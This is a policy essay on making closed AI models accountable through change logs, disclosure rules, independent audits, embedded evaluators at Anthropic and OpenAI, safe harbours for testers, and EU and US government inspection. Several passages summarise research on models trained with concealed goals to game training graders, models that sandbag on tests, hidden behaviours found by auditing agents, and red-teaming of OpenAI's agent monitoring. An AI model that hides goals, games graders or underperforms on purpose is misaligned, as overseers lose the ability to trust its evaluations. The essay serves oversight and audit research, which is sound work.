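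Changes to a model are the easiest thing to make public. The operator of the interface already knows when it replaced a model or altered a filter, and customers need the date to work out why their products started behaving differently. Outsiders can also check a public change log against their own monitoring. If a model's answers shift and the log lists no change, they can ask about that discrepancy. The exact wording of a new filter should stay confidential because publishing it could help people evade the filter.

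PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that, under a policy statement proposed by the US Federal Trade Commission, developers could face legal risk if they altered a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly telling users. A general duty to log changes would be simpler and would also cover changes made to cut costs.

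### How disclosure fails

A company can comply with a vague requirement by writing something vague. H.R. 8094 calls for a "sufficiently detailed" summary of data sources, but leaves the FTC to decide what is sufficient. GPT-5's system card lists information from the public internet, from partners, and from users and human trainers, a description that could fit almost any large language model. The EU's form has a similar weakness in places, recommending 20 words for a model's architecture and up to 300 for how the developer obtained and selected its data.

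Narrower questions get more useful answers because a company can't answer them with a general description, though it can still answer falsely. For example, a rule could require a company to disclose its five largest licensed sources, the dates when its web crawler ran, or whether it trains on paying customers' conversations by default.

False answers are harder to deal with. Under H.R. 8094, the FTC could demand documents and punish a company for lying, but it would first need a reason to suspect a lie. The bill requires no audit. The EU's code at least makes developers keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, so an investigator can compare what a company wrote at launch with what it wrote later. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants mandatory, independent audits. Public Knowledge, which called in 2024 for stricter duties on closed models,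 signed the letter. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of large frontier developers, according to Steptoe.

Even accurate documents are no use if nobody reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Consumers are unlikely to read system cards either. The four senators behind the AI Systems Transparency Act had earlier written to eight AI companies about their chatbots (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Katie Britt, they called model and system cards the closest thing AI has to nutrition labels. But nutrition labels are short and look the same on every packet, while system cards can run to more than a hundred pages and each developer chooses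 its own layout.

Most consumers would benefit only indirectly, through journalists, researchers and business customers who compare models on their behalf. The FTC's central website would help these readers because they could use software to collect the same facts about every covered model. The system-card option could make this harder if it let companies scatter those facts through a long report. Developers that use the option should still have to fill in a standard set of fields and link each one to the relevant page of the report.

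Documents for officials can go unread too. The EU's AI Office sees a model's documentation only if it asks, and a developer that expects no request has little reason to write carefully. Requiring developers to file the documentation when they launch a model would give the Office a record to consult after an incident. The Office would also need enough staff to check some of the filings before anything went wrong.

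## Giving auditors and independent researchers access

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines the model, whereas a disclosure law relies on the developer's own description. Most of the evidence about a closed model is inside the company, so an auditor with access to it can check claims that other outsiders can't. But the public then has to trust the auditor, which is hard if the developer chose the auditor, limited what they saw and approved what they published.

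*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) observes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Wan and colleagues' 2025 transparency index found that only some companies let outsiders assess a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given auditors much deeper access, but voluntarily and on very different terms.

### What an audit duty has to specify

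If a law required only "an independent audit", the developer could control most of the things that make an audit useful. The table compares wording a developer could satisfy with little effort and wording that would be harder to evade.

| Decision | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Assess the model's safety | Check a specific claim, such as that the training data contained no questions from a listed test |
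| Access | "Appropriate" access | A list, such as weights, earlier versions, training data, logs and interviews with staff |
| Choice and payment | The developer hires the auditor | A regulator assigns an auditor, and developers pay into a common fund |
| Publication | The developer approves the report | The auditor publishes, the developer can request cuts on listed grounds, and the regulator gets the full text |
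| Bad finding | Nothing specified | The developer must fix the fault or explain itself by a deadline, and the auditor tests again |

The EU's code of practice uses wording close to the weak version, because it calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

Auditors can test specific claims about a model, but they cannot determine whether it is safe overall. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm a developer's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Checking claims keeps the work manageable, but a developer that chooses the claims can leave out the ones that would fail. A statute should therefore set some of the questions and let the auditor add others.

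A bad finding has to reach someone who can act on it. If a bad finding automatically blocked a release, developers would have a strong reason to look for lenient auditors, so they should have less say in choosing the auditor when the consequences are harsher. Requiring developers to answer serious findings in writing is milder and would still give regulators a record to use if a developer ignored a warning.

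### What auditors find with more access

Outside auditors in 2024 could usually do little more than query a model, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued was too little for a serious audit. Queries easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Queries also reveal little about why a model fails. An auditor with access to the weights can search for failures systematically, or fine-tune the model to draw out abilities it doesn't normally show. Documents and training data help the auditor decide where to look. The paper drew on research into individual techniques and did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

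*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal. The model tried to give whatever answers would score well with the automated graders used in training, even if users would not want them. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

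One failed team is weak evidence. Searching the training data also helped the successful teams a lot, so the experiment supports access to data at least as much as access to weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder contest, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of them to sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test), and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team couldn't reliably identify them with any level of access. Querying the models wasn't enough, and reading their internal computations was more promising but inconsistent. Briefly training the sandbagging models on a single correct example of the task restored their full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who relied on this method would make some false accusations.

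According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), when METR tested OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that its own methods were not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

More access also doesn't guarantee better results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret political loyalty. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and asked it to find the behaviours. The agent did best with black-box tools that produced a wide variety of prompts. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did little to help the agent. Human experts might use them better, but a law that guarantees white-box access will achieve little if auditors lack the skill or time to use it.

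Some facts about a company can't be learned from its model's weights. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by METR in October 2026, describes how two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began, a gap that customers could not have found even with the weights. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

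A statute should give auditors and researchers the access each question requires. Checking whether test questions leaked into the training data requires searching that data, and checking for hidden abilities requires permission to fine-tune the model. Checking whether a company follows its own safety rules requires logs, documents and conversations with staff. For an earlier review of Anthropic, METR (2025) relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

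Open-weight developers have already provided access to the weights but nothing else that an audit duty would cover, so the rest of the duty should apply to them too.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

After the Hugging Face breach became public, Dario Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and said Anthropic would start immediately. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

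Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

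The first public result came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

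The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that readers of its publications couldn't have known about. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative. Unlike a disclosure rule alone, an audit that compares a company's public and private accounts can catch this kind of rounding.

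Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

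In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR also denied that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its November report was more useful to the public than Gyges expected, but METR still lacks the authority of bank supervisors, whom a bank can't ask to leave when it dislikes their findings.

Anthropic chose METR, and in September it also named an evaluator that it pays, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government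 funding would be better.

*A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund for assessments. Companies would no longer pay their own examiners directly, but the industry could still cut its contributions if it disliked the results, so a law should set the amounts. Donations can also help. METR reported in August that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few other evaluators could expect that much, and donors can also withdraw their support.

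### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower programme, in which each of four organisations examines an agreed subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
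| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | Problems that arise during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

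Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That is a fair objection to counting Goodfire's work as an audit, because its main audience is the company being examined, even though the work may well make the models safer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its assessors' access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can see the models' raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

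NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat, and that only two appear to have real permission to interview staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask for more names and that it expects the relationships to deepen. But an employee with bad news about the company may not want to wait for its approval, so a law requiring audits should let auditors speak to any employee in private and protect the employee from retaliation.

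Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a decent reason for this, since one engineer may be mistaken or out of date, but it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an inconvenient account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

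The worst restriction for public accountability is the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models. Outsiders can't test these models in any other way, and OpenAI has said that one of them was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. That is better than leaving the findings with the team under examination, but the committee is still part of the organisation, and the public won't know what it read.

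### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations, according to two people familiar with the talks.

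The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have moved on from that position in its talks with some evaluators.

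Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

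OpenAI's earlier terms for outside testers were stricter than its 2026 terms. Contract terms excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required some testers to get written approval before publishing anything. They also treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so a tester who found a dangerous answer before launch needed permission to mention it. Apollo says the 2026 terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

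A ban on censoring unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model more deceptive. The method may be a valuable secret, but readers can't judge the finding without knowing what the method is. METR's November report had this problem even though Anthropic didn't change the report's conclusions.

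The fear of leaks is partly justified. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a large amount of credit, and in May others probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes how the organization sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for unreleased models. An auditor that works for several developers is an attractive target, so a law that requires access should also set security standards for auditors.

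Developers have a stronger case for delaying publication than for controlling it. One principle reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) is that OpenAI should get time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers routinely give companies this time. But the law should limit the delay, perhaps to 90 days, because otherwise a company could keep a fault secret by never fixing it.

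METR has also used a combined report to protect individual companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could use in the public report. Combining the findings encourages cooperation, but the public can't easily tell which company has a particular problem.

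A statute could resolve most of these disputes by letting the regulator, rather than the developer, decide what to remove from the published report. The developer would mark each passage it wanted removed and give a reason from a short list, such as a trade secret or a security risk. The regulator would read the full report before deciding. The published version would mark each cut and give the reason for it. The auditor could always publish its conclusions and say how much they depended on missing evidence.

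### The White House Accord and Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI could end their evaluation programmes when the current agreements run out. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general) puts some political pressure on them to continue. Companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

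Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose auditors a month before they know the standards for the controls the auditors will presumably examine.

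The Accord applies to companies whether or not they publish weights, but it is a voluntary commitment, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The next administration could also drop it.

Signatories of the EU's code of practice, which is also voluntary, agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search and find nobody qualified. The second exception depends on how "qualified" is defined. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have.

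Congress is arguing over the same question. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so no public body would decide in advance who was fit to examine a developer. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even a damning evaluation would therefore have little direct effect in most cases. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

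The argument for licensing auditors is that developers could otherwise choose an undemanding one. A regulator could also revoke the licence of an auditor who misses obvious faults. But few organisations can currently do this work, and strict requirements could leave developers with only a handful of large consulting firms to choose from. NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements* warned that credentials can support the integrity of audits but may also restrict the supply of evaluators. Credential requirements could shut out small nonprofits, which have done much of the best work so far.

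A light licence would avoid most of that cost. It could require auditors to maintain adequate security, have no financial ties to the developer, and disclose any personal ties, without prescribing their testing methods, which change too quickly to be set by statute. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a regulator could require similar documentation from every auditor.

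Congress could also require audits without settling every detail of licensing. Until the FRONTIER Act or a similar law passes, a US developer can decide whether to admit auditors. Governments can also test models themselves instead of relying on audits by private bodies.

### Terms of use and safe harbours

Even an excellent auditor looks at only a few questions. Independent researchers may test for faults that nobody else thought of, such as poor medical advice in a minority language. To test a closed model, they need an account, and the developer sets the conditions for using it.

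Those conditions often forbid the most useful tests. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, has barred jailbreaking without the company's permission. A researcher who breaks such a rule may face a legal claim or lose their account, possibly through an automated ban before anyone reads their explanation. Researchers don't need an account to run the same experiment on a model they have downloaded.

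*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal and a technical remedy. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting security flaws. They would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, since a promise not to sue is of little use to researchers who have lost access to the model.

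Attackers could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for people in advance, or review suspensions through a fair appeals process. Under either approach, a developer could still act against someone extracting instructions for a weapon. But developers should not be the only ones to decide who counts as a researcher, because they might favour people who write kindly about them.

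In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California adopt safe harbours for outside evaluators. Other areas of law have not provided this protection. In October 2024, the US Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety testing from a copyright rule against bypassing technical controls, largely on the grounds that researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which the exemption couldn't change. A statute protecting evaluators would need to address those terms directly, as well as computer-misuse laws that can make unauthorised access a crime.

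Researchers also need a way to report the flaws they find. OpenAI and other developers run programmes that invite people to report security flaws and reward some of the reports. These programmes are better suited to problems such as stolen passwords than to models that give dangerous advice or treat one group of people worse than another. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard report form, programmes that accept a wider range of flaws, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, contributed to the paper. The shared centre would be especially useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

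Progress has been slow. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix them once they know. Developers can also change or close their existing programmes whenever they like.

A statutory safe harbour would cost little and would directly replace some of the scrutiny lost when a model is closed. It could protect anyone who tests a model without harming others or collecting users' personal data, and who gives the developer a fixed time to respond before publishing. Like the duty to log changes, it should bind whoever runs the interface. But it would protect only black-box testing, so researchers would still have no access to training data, incident logs or records of how people use the model.

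### Vetted researchers under EU law

The EU already requires large online platforms to share internal data with researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it gives researchers two routes. The simpler one requires a platform to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on its site, such as posts and how many people shared them. The other lets vetted researchers request data that the public can't see.

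A vetted researcher applies to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or ways to reduce them, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

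This solves two problems with the AI companies' programmes. The company under study doesn't choose the researcher, and it can't refuse access just because it objects. The duty to publish also means the findings can't stay confidential.

The law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but vetted researchers couldn't request non-public data under it until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. That month, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data independently, a restriction much like an AI developer's ban on testing.

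An AI version would need a different list of data. Researchers might request samples of conversations with personal details removed, records of incidents, results of internal tests, or continued access to a model the company has withdrawn. Conversations are the hardest to share, because people tell chatbots things they would never post in public, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them. Regulators could have researchers analyse the conversations on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Only auditors, not researchers, should get access to model weights, because of the risk of leaks.

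The law should also set deadlines for each step. A social network changes gradually, but a developer may replace a model within months, so a researcher who waited two years for data would be studying a model that nobody used any more.

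## Government inspection in place of public scrutiny

Governments can examine closed models more thoroughly than the public can and, where the law allows, without the developer's permission. They usually keep their findings confidential, so the public has to trust officials instead of the developer. The European Union gives its inspectors strong powers under published rules. The White House reviews some American models under rules it refuses to publish, and developers take part by agreement.

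### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The table lists the enforcement tools from mildest to most severe.

| Tool | When the Commission can use it | What it can obtain or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | At any time | Answers the developer chooses to give |
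| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether a developer is complying | Technical documentation and other necessary details |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | After consulting the AI Board, which represents EU member states, if documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model through its interface, source code or other means |
| Measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
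| Fine (Article 101) | After sending preliminary findings and hearing the developer's reply | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission calls informal dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve. It doesn't have to use those powers in a fixed order. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if its requests under Article 91 have produced too little information, but Article 92 lets it start an evaluation straight away to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can also impose a fine early, because Article 101 covers misleading answers and refusals to give access as well as breaches of the main duties.

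Under *Article 93*, the Commission can demand safeguards against systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for the harshest measures, which are restricting or recalling a model. If a developer offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law. None of the four articles in the table mentions such interim orders, so a developer might argue in court that the regulation goes further than the Act. In an ordinary case, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

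The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### How deep an inspection can go

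Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and any access the developer gives its own employees, in addition to an interface and source code. It can therefore see more than OpenAI's private assessors can, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer doesn't choose the experts but can object to them.

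These powers apply equally to open and closed models but are most useful for closed ones. The Commission can download an open-weight model without asking, but it needs its legal powers to see secret training data or internal test results. Withdrawal also works better on closed models, because nobody can recall published weights.

Inspectors also have to know when to inspect, which the AI Act's gap around unreleased models makes harder. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Gao also describes separate complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on a model, and whistleblowers. Outsiders can use these channels to prompt an inspection, even if they never see the results.

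### The White House's unpublished framework

The United States has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security, and by 1 August officials had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. The White House showed it to selected technology companies that month. Smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly absent, as Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

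Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, says the framework covers certain models whose developers don't release their code. Outsiders can't confirm this because they can't read the framework's text. If it is correct, the framework is one of the few arrangements aimed specifically at closed models.

It is also unclear how voluntary the process is. In June the government reportedly asked Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). In July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models before general release. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. CNBC's two sources were anonymous, and a White House official told the network that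 the government doesn't approve releases.

Both accounts could be true. A company may have no legal duty to wait for the government and still decide that ignoring it would be unwise. That would give officials much of the power of a licensing system without a published rule or a formal decision that a company could challenge.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group.

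### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and it sued on 1 September. The organisation argues that the White House created the process without legislation and is choosing, without oversight from Congress, who gets access to an important technology (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

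By mid-September, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" it names, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for AI companies. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

It did have to describe each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the list:

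- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claims exemptions for national security, cybersecurity information and internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record it cites on legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists.

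The list contains no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the only document on legal authority is a draft older than the order Trump signed in June. The draft may contain good legal advice, but the public still doesn't know what law, if any, the government is relying on.

The reasons for withholding are stronger for some records than others. Attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a hacking model to choose targets, and competitors could use it to identify a company's customers. Neither concern is a reason to keep secret which kinds of model the government reviews or how long a review takes. The framework may include sensitive test results or thresholds, but officials could remove those and publish the rest. They say that no part can be separated safely, a claim only a judge who reads the document can test. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported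 the refusal in November.

Freedom-of-information law is a slow remedy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer simple requests. A developer can launch and replace a model in that time, so a duty to publish would work better than a right to request information.

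### The UK institute's lost access

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release since the government set it up in 2023. It has no legal right to the models and depends on companies sharing them voluntarily. In September 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

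A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already kept the institute from testing Mythos 5.1, which the company offered only to a group of US organisations.

The request came as both companies were launching new products. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the institute would not get access to test these models. British officials could presumably still use the public versions like any customer, but not in time to warn of a problem before launch.

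On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed the decision and that companies could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

The institute is well funded and had good relations with the companies, but it lost access because another government asked the companies to stop cooperating. Restoring its access depended on the same kind of political decision. A British law requiring access would have given the companies a legal reason to resist, though it couldn't have protected them from a conflicting American order. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

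The EU's legal powers would not have fully solved this problem either. They mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, whereas the British institute normally tests models before release. To guarantee early access, a country could forbid companies to sell a model there until its inspectors had seen it. Companies might then launch later in that country or not at all, and a country with a small market has less power to impose such a condition than the EU or the United States.

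### When secrecy is justified

Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as detailed results on biological weapons or a safeguard bypass that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret.

Confidentiality also makes it easier for a government to ask for trade secrets. A company that expects its training methods to appear in a public file will fight the request, possibly for years. It has less reason to resist if only a few officials will see them. The EU regulation protects business secrets and requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential.

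Speed is another advantage. The White House produced its framework within two months of Trump's order, while the disclosure bill H.R. 8094 would give the Federal Trade Commission a year just to write rules. Officials can also change a secret test as soon as a new danger appears. But the framework's text was finished in August, so speed no longer justifies withholding it.

All these reasons concern particular details of a review. They don't justify hiding its existence, its purpose or the law behind it.

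### What secrecy can hide

Regulators who work closely with companies may come to share their assumptions. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this could happen even to an office with strong powers. Developers decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. An inspector who accepts those decisions can verify every number and still miss the most important judgement. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, so that the AI Office can see and compare them without dictating which ones companies make.

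Independent researchers look for many different faults, but a single government office reviewing a model confidentially has one set of priorities. If it overlooks a problem, nobody else has the evidence to correct the mistake.

Secrecy also makes political favouritism hard to detect. If officials delayed a model, the public couldn't tell whether they did so because it was dangerous or because its developer had annoyed the president. Allen accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how their technology could be used. In the best-known case, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). These designations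 were formal decisions that judges could examine, but an informal request to postpone a launch may leave courts with nothing to review.

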